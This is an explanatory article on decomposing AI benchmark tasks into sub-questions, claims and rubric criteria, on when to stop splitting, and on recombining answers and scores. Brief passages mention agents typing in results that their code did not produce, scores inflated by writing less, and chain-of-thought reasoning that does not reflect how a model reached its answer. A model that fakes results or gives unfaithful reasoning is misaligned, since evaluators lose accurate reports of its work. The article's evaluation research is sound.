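# Splitting test questions for AI: when to stop dividing a task and how to put the parts back together

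## What is being split when a test task is split?

A language model is a computer program that responds to requests by producing text, or actions written as text. Developers and outside testers measure these models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking method. Some tasks are single questions with short answers. In others, the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line, for example to repair a program or write a researched report. Test designers often split tasks of either kind into smaller parts, which is called decomposition. The size of the parts when the splitting stops is called the granularity.

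### Why designers split tasks

The simplest way to mark a task is pass or fail, and on a large task that discards most of what happened. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring how reliably agents handle long tasks, gives a plain case: an agent that completes eight of ten sub-tasks and an agent that completes one of ten both score zero. (A sub-task is a part that a model can attempt, and a marker can mark, on its own.)

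The same loss appears in real results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 software changes to make in large, unfamiliar codebases. Four of the models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass/fail score would have put them almost level. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly ahead of the other three. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Mac desktop tasks, a larger and a smaller UI-TARS model each passed 1.4% of 140 tasks, or about two, but they scored 12.9% and 8.9% on the checkpoints within all the tasks.

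An agent that achieves nothing can still earn partial credit in *MacAgentBench*, because a few of the checkpoints require only that the agent leave existing files undamaged. One pairing of model and software completed no tasks and still received a small score. Vrdoljak and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any task in which an untouched codebase scored above zero.

It is also hard to tell from a single verdict what went wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A²E*, compared nine harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and controls its working loop) across 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77, while planning, tool use and efficiency varied much more widely, so harnesses with similar final results worked in quite different ways. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked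 from its final score to be poor at reusing a state it had reached earlier in the task. Checkpoints showed that it had mostly never reached that state, so its ability to reuse it had hardly been tested.

Narrow requirements are also easier to check, both for a person and for a judge (a language model that marks another model's output). *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers and found that an expert could need tens of hours to mark one attempt.

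### The question, the answer and the marking scheme

Designers split three different things. To see how they differ, suppose a test asks how many years passed between the openings of the Eiffel Tower and the Empire State Building. The tower opened in 1889 and the building in 1931, so the reference answer, which the test's authors supply for comparison, is 42.

| What the designer splits | Parts in the example |
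|---|---|
| The question, into sub-questions | In what year did the Eiffel Tower open? In what year did the Empire State Building open? What is the difference between the two years? |
| A model's answer, into claims | The tower opened in 1889. It opened for a world's fair. The fair was in Paris. The Empire State Building opened in 1931. The gap was 42 years. |
| The marking scheme, into criteria | Gives 1889 (weight 0.25). Gives 1931 (weight 0.25). Gives 42 (weight 0.5). |

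Splitting the question changes what the model has to do, at least if it sees the parts. In *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) developed a notation for such splits and collected nearly 84,000 questions written in it. Each question becomes an ordered list of simple steps, and a later step can refer to an earlier one's result by number. One of their examples has the same form as the Eiffel question. To find how many more red objects than blue ones there are, the steps are to find the red and blue objects, count each group, and subtract.

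The designer can write the sub-questions in advance, or the model can produce them itself. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation to produce an answer, points out that a split made by people spares the model from planning but cannot adapt to an unusual input. A model can adapt its own split to the input, but it may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one. When the model makes the split, the score also measures how well it plans.

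The answer is split after the model has replied. The claims in the table come from an imagined reply that mentioned the world's fair as well as the dates. They are atomic claims, which means a marker can check each one as a single true or false fact. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used this method on biographies written by language models, because a long answer is rarely all true or all false. Even among single sentences, 40% of those by ChatGPT contained both supported and unsupported information. In the paper's illustration, one text has 66.7% of its facts supported and another has 10.0%, but a method that demanded full support would give both zero.

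Because the claims come from the reply, a fact the reply leaves out produces no claim and does not lower the score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how much of a model's reply is supported, and that a model can raise it by writing less.

A rubric is a marking scheme that lists criteria. Whoever writes it decides in advance what a good answer should contain, so an omission loses marks. The model may still attempt the task in one piece without seeing the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of granularity. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each aspect of quality, and an atomic rubric, such as the Eiffel one, yields a set of yes-or-no decisions.

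### Lists, chains, trees and graphs

The parts of a decomposition can relate to one another in several ways. If they form a list, a marker can assess them in any order. The claims in the table form a list, at least when they are checked against an encyclopedia.

In a chain, each step uses the result of the one before. The Eiffel question is not quite a chain, since you can find either date without the other. It would become one if it supplied the year 1931 and described the tower only as the tallest structure in Paris. The model would then have to identify the structure, find its opening year, and subtract. Cybench, a test of hacking skill, has sub-questions that form chains.

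A tree has parts inside parts. The Eiffel rubric could have a heading for correct dates, with a criterion for each building under it, and a second heading for the correct difference. The parts that are not divided further are called leaves, and the marker awards marks at the leaves of a tree-shaped rubric. PaperBench arranges its requirements as a tree. Research on how models reason, such as the survey by Yang and colleagues, also uses "tree" to mean a search among alternative routes to an answer, only one of which needs to succeed. The branches of a rubric are not alternatives in this sense.

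A graph records which parts need the results of which others. For the Eiffel question, an arrow would run from each date to the subtraction. Wolfson and colleagues represent all their questions as directed acyclic graphs, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Unlike a chain or a tree, where each part belongs to only one parent, such a graph can show that several later steps use the same result. To find the authors with more than 500 papers, one of their decompositions first lists the authors, then finds their papers, counts the papers for each author, and keeps the authors with more than 500. All three later steps use the list of authors.

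### Sufficiency, overlap and dependence

A decomposition of a task T into parts P₁ to Pₙ has sufficiency if satisfying every part guarantees that T is satisfied. The idea is older than language models. In requirements engineering, the branch of software design concerned with what a system must do, *Multi-dimensional Goal Refinement in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by Inoue, Hayashi and colleagues, describes it as logical entailment, meaning that the parent goal holds if the sub-goals hold. Starace and colleagues rely on the same condition when they mark only the leaves of a rubric and treat the result as a judgement of the whole attempt.

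Sufficiency fails in the Eiffel example if the rubric has criteria for the two dates but none for the difference, because a reply can then get full marks without answering the question. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) documents a less obvious failure. A model wrote a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixed up different people, but it scored 100% because Wikipedia supported each claim when checked separately. The paragraph would still have misled a reader, because it falsely implied that all the claims were about the same man, and no single claim contained that error.

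A set of parts can be sufficient for a correct answer even if some of them are unnecessary. For example, a reply of "42" answers the question correctly but fails both date criteria. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the test writers wanted to see the working. Vrdoljak and colleagues did not, and they mostly avoided checking how a program works internally so that any reasonable solution could earn full credit.

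Overlap means that two parts test the same thing. If the Eiffel rubric had one criterion for giving 1889 and another for placing the tower's opening in the 1880s, a single fact would earn or lose two marks. Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric rules this out by requiring mutually independent criteria. Lists of claims can also overlap. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a fact that appears in two claims counts twice.

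Dependence means that success on one part affects success on another. Suppose a model gives 1887, the year construction of the tower began, then 1931, and correctly subtracts to get 44. It scores 0.25 if the marker requires a difference of 42, because it loses the marks for both the first date and the difference, but 0.75 if the marker checks the subtraction against the model's own dates. The list of criteria does not settle which method to use. Min and colleagues met the same difficulty in biographies, where some facts rested on earlier unsupported statements. They also found more errors towards the end of each text, and think this is probably partly because errors carry forward.

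Careful wording can remove most overlap, but not the dependence between steps when later ones use earlier results. The requirement that criteria be independent is therefore hard to meet for the long tasks that designers most want to split.

### Splitting too little and splitting too much

A task is under-decomposed when its parts are too large for anyone to solve, mark or diagnose reliably. It is over-decomposed when the parts are so small that they hide context, dependencies or omissions, or when further splitting raises the cost with no gain. Whether a split is too coarse or too fine depends on the purpose of the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to decide first why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later decision, including how they score. It also advises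 them to measure the components of an ability separately, or at least to keep those components from confounding the ability of interest.

If a tester wants to know whether a model can handle questions like the Eiffel one unaided, giving the model the three sub-questions is over-decomposition, because the designer has already done the planning by identifying the two dates needed. For a developer who wants to find a fault, the same three sub-questions are about right and the undivided question is too coarse, since a wrong answer of 44 could come from either date or from the arithmetic. If the aim is to mark answers with little effort, a program can compare the final number with 42, and separate criteria for the dates only add work. No program can compare a whole long report with a reference answer, so small criteria may be the only practical way to mark one.

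Published tests also show that how finely to split a task depends on what the split is for. Wolfson and colleagues provided a coarser version of their notation for questions about written passages, because a model of that time was more likely to go wrong if it had to find "Jane" and then her birthdate in separate steps than if it looked for Jane's birthdate in one. Similarly, *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) cites evidence that putting several tasks into one prompt can improve performance on all of them. For marking, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) pairs checks on single steps with checks on the whole run, because redundant tool calls and gaps in coverage cannot be seen in any one step. *Beyond End-to-End Success* likewise recommends reporting both success on the whole task, which measures overall reliability, and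 checkpoint results, which locate the failures.

### Recomposition and aggregation

Putting the parts back together can mean either of two operations. Recomposition combines partial answers into one solution to the original task. In the Eiffel example, this is the subtraction, which gives a number of years. Aggregation combines the marks on the parts into one score.

*MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used recomposition to build a benchmark of 1,315 laborious questions. One is whether women are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones in European countries, and its evidence is spread across 719 Wikipedia pages. Paid workers answered about 90,000 small intermediate questions, and programs then filtered, counted and compared their answers to derive the final ones. *MONACO* calls this aggregating the answers, but it doesn't involve marks.

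*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long command-line tasks, supplies a typical formula for aggregation. If rₖ is the score on sub-task k, between 0 and 1, and wₖ is its weight, the score for the task is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If a model finds both dates in the Eiffel question but subtracts incorrectly and gives 52, recomposition has failed and the answer is wrong. Aggregation under the rubric in the table still gives the reply a score of (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1, or 0.5. With equal weights, the same reply would score two thirds.

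## When should the splitting stop?

A designer could keep dividing almost any task. "The program works" can be split into functions, and each function into behaviours, until each new part takes more effort to write and mark than it is worth. Designers use a stopping rule to decide when a part needs no further splitting. The rule can limit how long a part takes to check, how much loss a failure would cause, how hard the part is for a model, or how many requirements it contains. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, instead takes its parts from the steps of scientists' own work, and some rubric writers keep splitting until a criterion separates good responses from bad ones.

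### Checking time

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025. It covers 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. An agent receives a paper and has to write code that reproduces its experiments, without seeing the original code or the rubric. The testers run the submission on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed in. A judge then marks the submission.

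Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The root of each rubric is a single requirement, that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. That requirement splits into the separate contributions, which split into specific outcomes, such as training a named model with the settings the paper lists. Starace and colleagues kept splitting until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. They ended with 8,316 leaves, the requirements that are not split further.

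The limit protects the marking by keeping each question narrow, but it doesn't restrict the number of leaves. One paper has 69 and another has 1,963. The average is 416, and marking that many at 15 minutes each would take 104 hours. Experts needed only tens of hours per submission, so a typical leaf probably takes much less than 15 minutes.

PaperBench has so many leaves because it gives partial credit. Each leaf checks whether the code looks correct, whether a particular run took place, or whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues point out that the results leaves would be enough by themselves, because replicating a paper means matching its results. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves, about 7%, check results. The rest reward an agent for getting part of the way. In the rubric with 1,963 leaves, 1,815 check that runs took place and 22 check results.

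Starace and colleagues state that every split in the tree has sufficiency, which justifies marking only the leaves, but they did not test this experimentally. The claim rests on the rubric writers' care and the original authors' approval. A time limit cannot guarantee sufficiency, because a designer can divide a requirement into quick checks and still leave something out.

Each requirement also has a weight relative to its siblings, the other parts of the same parent. The designers set the weights by hand, according to importance rather than difficulty. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Repeating this up the tree gives a score at the root.

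Starace and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small tree whose root comes to 55%. Its numbers fit a root with three branches of equal weight, scoring 0.75, 0.4 and 0.5. The branch that scores 0.4 has two parts, one with a weight of 2 and a score of 0.25, the other with a weight of 3 and a score of 0.5:

(2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.4.

The root is then (0.75 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.55.

The part with a weight of 2 accounts for two fifths of one third of the final score, or about 13%, and dividing it into a hundred leaves would not change that. Averaging up the tree therefore keeps a branch from counting more just because it was split more finely, which matters a good deal when the time limit produces such uneven numbers of leaves. Papers also count equally in the overall average, whatever the size of their rubrics.

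Writing a rubric and its clarifications took many tens of hours per paper, spread over several weeks, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to do it well. Models of the time could summarise a paper but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

Marking costs money too, because the judge considers each leaf separately and rereads the paper and the relevant files each time. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, marking one submission cost about $66, against an estimated $1,200 for a human expert. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues marked five partial replications by hand and compared the results leaf by leaf. o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.49 for random marking. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes leaves that should fail or fails leaves that should pass.) The larger o1 model did barely better, at 0.84, and cost $830 per paper.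 o3-mini's marking is useful, but its accuracy was also 0.83, so it marked about one leaf in six wrongly.

A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, keeps only the leaves about code. The testers don't run the submission, and marking costs about $10 a paper. But for o1, scores on the code leaves had only a 0.48 correlation with scores on the full rubric, so they accounted for about 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared). Leaves that are quick to check can therefore be weak evidence of whether the replication worked.

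Researchers use the cheaper version anyway. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used it because of the cost of full marking, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the 2025 comparison with human marks, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.59, not far above random, although that figure covers all three kinds of leaf. The 15-minute limit is for a human expert, so a leaf that meets it may still be too hard for a weak judge to mark.

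The choice of leaves also makes a large difference to how capable models appear. In 2025 the best agent in the main PaperBench experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6%. Those model scores are now out of date. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published code-only scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. In April, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had reported full-rubric scores of 29.45% for GPT-5.5 and 33.73% for the best version of the team's own multi-agent system. Marking all 20 papers once cost the team about $832. The April and August figures come from different models and judges, so the gap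 between them is not a clean measure of how much harder the full rubric is, and newer models would probably do better on it.

*PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026), a more recent benchmark, has 93 tasks in other sciences, including chemistry, photonics and robotics. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.08% of the marks on average but scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. The rubrics are much smaller than PaperBench's, with a median of 38 criteria per task, and each task took about ten hours of expert work. Before admitting a task, the designers scored successful, partly successful and invalid attempts to see whether the rubric distinguished between them. Unlike an estimate of marking time, this checks the split directly.

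The rubrics in *PAPERBENCHX* would be shorter even with the same judge, because each task covers a key experiment rather than a whole paper. Their size therefore doesn't show that better judges allow smaller rubrics. Starace and colleagues do predict, in an appendix, that a more reliable judge will need a less finely divided rubric, which would reduce the work of writing one, but they leave the trade-off for others to study. They also say that many different rubrics for the same papers would be as valid as theirs.

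*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) offers some evidence that strong judges still benefit from a rubric. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a rubric written for each task gave more consistent rankings that agreed better with human ones than a fixed set of instructions for all tasks did. The comparison tested only whether a task-specific rubric helps, so it doesn't show how large the rubric's leaves should be.

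### Tolerable loss

A time limit treats a trivial requirement and a vital one alike if both take ten minutes to check. Under an older rule, from the study of how people work with machines, analysts stop dividing a task when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptable, so they put the most effort where failure matters most. The rule is part of hierarchical task analysis, a method for breaking a job into goals and sub-goals. Annett and Duncan published it in 1967, when analysts were using the method to plan training for steel and petrochemical plants, and Annett restates it in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003).

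Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new server, and the company will accept an expected loss of $100 from any one part of the task. The $100 figure is invented.

| Part | Probability of failure | Cost of failure | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the old records | 0.02 | $50,000 | $1,000 | Split |
| Copy the records across | 0.10 | $2,000 | $200 | Split |
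| Email the staff afterwards | 0.30 | $20 | $6 | Stop |

The backup rarely fails but needs the closest attention, and the designer can leave the email whole even though it goes wrong most often. Splitting the backup might show that writing the file fails once in 1,000 attempts, an expected loss of $50, while checking that the file can be restored fails 19 times in 1,000, an expected loss of $950. The designer can then stop splitting the writing step and look further into the restore check.

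The reasoning comes partly from systems analysis. If the errors of two components are unrelated, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up. If the typical errors are 3 and 4 units, the total is √(9 + 16) = 5. Halving the larger error reduces the total to about 3.6, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to about 4.3. It is therefore more useful to find the largest source of error and work on that.

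Annett says the rule's main benefit is that it keeps the analysis to a minimum while directing attention to the parts critical for success. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, called the method a core approach in ergonomics after more than 30 years of continuous use. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers, repeats the rule and warns that a large hierarchy takes a lot of work to maintain, because analysts have to renumber tasks and revise plans whenever they move something.

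Test designers could apply the same arithmetic to marks, multiplying the chance of a wrong mark by the leaf's share of the final score. With a one-in-ten chance of error, a leaf worth 20% of the score contributes an expected error of two percentage points, while a leaf worth 0.1% contributes a hundredth of a point. The first is worth splitting if smaller questions would make the marking more reliable. The second could probably be merged with its neighbours, even if it meets a 15-minute limit.

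The rule is hard to apply because, as Annett concedes, analysts often have to estimate both the chance of a failure and its cost. In the example, if the true chance of a failure in writing the backup file were one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $500 and the decision would change. The rule matters most for rare, costly failures, which are also the ones an analyst is least likely to have enough data on.

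Applying the limit to each part separately also creates a loophole. Copying the records has an expected loss of $200. Splitting them into four batches with an expected loss of $50 each puts every batch under the $100 limit, but the total expected loss is still $200. The designer has to track the total or have a better reason to stop. According to Annett, the obvious reason to stop is that the analyst has found the source of the error and can propose a remedy.

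The rule also produces parts of very different sizes. This is sensible for finding dangerous faults but less helpful for a benchmark that measures progress, because an agent may do a lot of work on a large, low-risk part and receive no credit until it finishes that part.

### Solver reliability

Annett also observes that the right level of detail depends on who will do the task. A training programme for novices needs far more detail than a study of how experienced operators will cope with new equipment. For a language model, this suggests splitting the task until the model can do each part consistently.

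Sypherd and Belle's advice to people who build agents is roughly to divide the task, test a model on the pieces, and divide again where the model is unreliable. Their example is a meal assistant for someone who eats fish but not meat. The user has rice, beans and tomatoes, and wants the assistant to find a recipe they will like and order any missing ingredients. The request splits into those two tasks, and the first can split again into retrieving recipes with those ingredients and choosing the one that best suits the user. Whether to make the second split depends on how well the model handles both steps together. Sypherd and Belle suggest it may be easier to start with the smallest pieces and combine them than to search for the fewest pieces that work.

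Following the rule makes the final result more reliable. If a task has ten steps and failures are independent, a 95% success rate per step gives the whole task about a 60% chance of success, while a 99% rate gives it about a 90% chance. A builder who wants a dependable system therefore has good reason to find the weak step and divide it.

It takes many trials to establish that a model succeeds "consistently", however. A model with a true success rate of only 74% would succeed in ten out of ten trials about one time in 20. To rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence, a tester would need 59 successes in a row for every part. Changing the prompt can alter the results, as Sypherd and Belle point out, so the tester may have to repeat the trials after each revision.

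The greater problem for a benchmark is that the right place to stop changes as models improve. When PaperBench appeared, o1 scored 43.4% on the code leaves. Sixteen months later Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on them, though with a different judge and agent setup. A designer who had divided those leaves until o1 could do each one reliably would have made the parts much too small for the later model. The extra divisions would also have given it a plan it could have made itself. Even within one year, the strongest and weakest models in a comparison would need different splits.

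Sub-tasks chosen this way are also poor at telling models apart. If the designer keeps only parts that a model can already do, that model will get nearly full marks on all of them, and the test will measure only whether it can make the plan and put the results together. So the rule suits someone building a system, or trying to find a particular model's limit, much better than someone writing a test meant to last.

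The opposite practice also ties a test to the models of its time. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) built a 31-question test of Saudi dialect and culture, with questions by native speakers. They tried each question on a model before writing its rubric, and revised or discarded any that the model answered perfectly. The questions are difficult for 2026 models partly because of this selection. The rubrics don't depend on the models in the same way, since the experts derived the positive criteria from the correct answers before looking at any response they would score.

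### One requirement that can fail on its own

Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues required each of those criteria to test exactly one thing, so that a response cannot be both right and wrong under the same criterion. The criteria must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole correct answer. Annett similarly holds that the parts of a job should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

A mark is easy to interpret when each criterion checks only one thing. If a criterion is "gives the right date and place", a fail could mean a wrong date, a wrong place or both. With separate criteria for the date and the place, the marker can record which was wrong.

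A designer can test a proposed split by imagining responses. Requirements A and B are separate if one possible response meets A and fails B, and another fails A and meets B. If every response that meets B must also meet A, then A adds nothing once B has passed. PaperBench deliberately breaks this rule to give partial credit. A submission whose results match the paper's must have run the experiment, but it earns marks both for running the experiment and for matching the results.

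Imagining responses does not settle where one requirement ends, because a determined designer can nearly always think of another response that is only partly right. One of the Saudi questions is about a word for a person who is well-mannered and socially intelligent, which models tend to reduce to "good" or "nice". A response that explains only the manners is half right, so under the rule the question needs two criteria. But social intelligence might mean both understanding a situation and acting well in it, and a response could mention one without the other. A native speaker might also say that the word names a single quality and that even the first split was artificial. Researchers who split answers into atomic claims have similar disputes.

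In PaperBench, for example, one leaf requires a program to sort reward values (scores for how well a learning system is doing) into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. An expert could check this in a few minutes, so the leaf is small enough under the time limit. But it arguably contains more than one requirement, since a program could rescale correctly and then wrongly round to the nearest whole number. The leaf's instructions also conflict when a rescaled reward is exactly 1. Multiplying gives 32, which would be a thirty-third bin because the bins start at 0. A program that moves this value into the top bin keeps to 32 bins but departs from the recipe, so one marker might pass it and another might fail it.

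When to stop splitting also depends on the purpose of the test, and a part is "atomic" if it is small enough for that purpose. One criterion is enough to check whether the program divides rewards into a suitable number of ranges, but three or four would be better for finding out which instructions agents misread.

Overlap is hard to remove too. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues sorted errors into nine categories and acknowledge that two of them, "Language Mixing" and "Ambiguous Framing", overlap. A response in the wrong kind of Arabic could count as either, and they describe the boundary as a modelling choice. The choice matters because Ambiguous Framing accounted for 37.3% of the 466 errors and was their leading explanation of how models fail.

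Their scoring can also penalise one mistake twice. The ban on overlap covers the positive criteria, but markers also deduct points for errors a response introduces. One question asks about an expression of thanks that literally means "may God whiten your face". A model that explains it as a remark about skin colour misses the marks for the correct meaning and may lose more for giving a false one. That may be fair, since a confident wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The designers deliberately allow scores below zero, and the lowest on a single question was −44.8%.

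### The same task under two rules

Suppose a paper reports that a new spam filter makes fewer errors than an old one on three collections of email, and an agent has to reproduce the finding. The paper specifies three features of the new filter and two of the old. The table shows the task split under a 15-minute limit and under the one-requirement rule. The times are estimates of how long an imagined expert would take.

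| Branch | Leaves under the 15-minute limit | Leaves under the one-requirement rule |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | Matches the paper's description (12 minutes) | Reads the subject line and the body; ignores words that occur fewer than five times; blocks messages that score above 0.9 |
| Old filter | Matches the paper's description (10 minutes) | Reads only the subject line; blocks any message with a listed word |
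| Result | New filter makes fewer errors on all three collections (5 minutes) | Fewer errors on collection A; fewer on B; fewer on C |

The time limit gives three leaves and the one-requirement rule gives eight. Each branch has a weight of one third, divided equally among its leaves. Suppose the agent builds the old filter correctly but sets the new one to block messages that score above 0.5, and the new filter does better than the old one on collections A and B but worse on C.

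Under the time limit, the submission passes only the leaf for the old filter and scores 33%. Under the one-requirement rule, the same submission with the same branch weights scores (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 3, or 78%.

The eight leaves are more useful to a developer, who can see the wrong threshold and the loss on collection C and test whether one caused the other. If so, a single mistake lost the submission two marks. From the three leaves, the developer can see only that something is wrong with the new filter and with the result. But a score of 78% makes a submission that failed to reproduce the finding look better than it is.

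The eight leaves can be split further. For example, "Reads the subject line and the body" contains two requirements, since a program could read one and not the other. Splitting that leaf raises the score to 81%, because the new filter meets three of four requirements instead of two of three. A submission that meets every requirement gets 100% under all of these splits, so designers who disagree about where to stop can still agree about which submissions succeed completely.

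## How are partial answers reassembled into one solution?

In the Eiffel example, recombining the partial answers takes a single subtraction, which a program can do. For larger tasks, a language model usually combines the answers, and the method depends on how the parts relate.

### Substitution

In a chain, a program inserts the answer to one step into the wording of the next. The steps in the chain version of the Eiffel question are "What is the tallest structure in Paris?", "In what year did [answer 1] open?" and "What is 1931 minus [answer 2]?" When the model answers "the Eiffel Tower" to the first, the program replaces "[answer 1]" with those words and sends the second. The model can answer each step without seeing the original question or its earlier work.

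*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses systems that pass only the task information and intermediate results from one stage to the next. It assumes that if every stage is correct, the final answer is correct too. This is the sufficiency condition applied to solutions instead of marks, and careless wording can violate it. If the model gives the correct but vague answer "the tower" to the first question, the second becomes "In what year did the tower open?", which nobody could answer. A wrong answer does more damage because errors accumulate along a chain and the later steps may look sound.

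*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) adds a last step to the chain, in which the model sees both sub-questions and both answers and gives the final answer. The method is for diagnosis only, since it needs correct sub-questions written in advance. Another version supplies the correct sub-answers, so any remaining error must come from combining them.

### Merging

When the parts are of the same kind, such as lists, counts or passages of text, a model or a program can merge them into one larger result. For example, a model can sort 7, 3, 1, 3, 9, 2 by sorting 7, 3, 1 in one call and 3, 9, 2 in another. The merge then repeatedly takes the smaller of the numbers at the front of the two sorted lists, turning 1, 3, 7 and 2, 3, 9 into 1, 2, 3, 3, 7, 9.

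Partial answers have to contain the information needed to combine them, which can differ from what the original question asks for. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one model call reads 1, 9, 12 and another reads 2, 8, 15. If each returns its second-smallest number, the merge receives 9 and 8, and the correct answer, 2, is lost. Each call has to return its two smallest numbers instead. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planning model rewrites the instructions to ask for them.

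Code modules need new code to join them. If one module reads appointments from a file and another draws a calendar, someone has to write the code that passes the appointments from the first to the second, and then run the two together. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol, as the main agent, could hand work to sub-agents. When the prompt asked for parallel work, the sub-agents wrote and repaired modules and the main agent integrated them. When it only allowed delegation, the main agent wrote the code itself and used sub-agents just to probe the program it had to reproduce.

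For a long document, a model can summarise each chapter and then summarise the summaries. The final summary can include only information that is in the chapter summaries. If chapter 3 of a novel mentions a spare key in passing and chapter 30 reveals that the thief used it, the summary of chapter 3 will probably omit the key.

### A final call that receives every answer

A more flexible method is to give the model the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and ask for a conclusion. If the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the final prompt contains the years the two bands formed, 1996 and 2004, and the model answers yes.

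*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, 2023) compared three ways of reaching a final answer. One of its example questions is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning freely and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a sub-question, answers it, and continues in the same context (the text it is working from) until it has enough information to answer the original question. If the question is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the sub-questions might be what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is.

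In factored decomposition, the model first lists sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. Each sub-question that doesn't depend on an unanswered one goes to the model in a fresh context, without the original question or the other sub-questions. The model then receives the answers as a list and revises the remaining sub-questions, for instance by replacing a reference to an earlier answer with the answer itself (e.g. "Great Dane"). This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. In a final call, the model answers the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers in its context.

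Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. They couldn't observe that process directly, so they used indirect tests. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed, and they planted a mistake in one step and let the model continue from there. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model was a relative of Claude 1.3, and the 1,200 questions included 300 from each of four multiple-choice tests.

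| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% | 10.8 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% | 20.5 |

A higher number in the last column means the answer depended on more of the reasoning. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples in the prompt but without any written reasoning.

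Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, but its reasoning was more faithful on most of the tests. Both effects plausibly come from answering each sub-question in a fresh context. A model asked only about the size of a Great Dane cannot be swayed by a user's hint about the pouch, but it also lacks any helpful information in the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write sub-questions that made no sense on their own, then repeat them without fixing them.

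Comparing the two decomposition methods helps separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of fresh contexts. Putting the reasoning into question-and-answer form within one context accounted for most of the increased sensitivity to planted mistakes. However, when the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy still fell by 29.1 points, more than with chain of thought. Only fresh contexts reduced that loss, to 9.2 points. Under this condition, factored decomposition was the most accurate method as well as the most faithful.

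Faithfulness has a drawback, though, because a final answer that changes when someone plants a mistake in the reasoning will presumably also change when the model makes its own mistake. A model whose chain of thought is unfaithful may still reach the right answer despite an error in its written steps.

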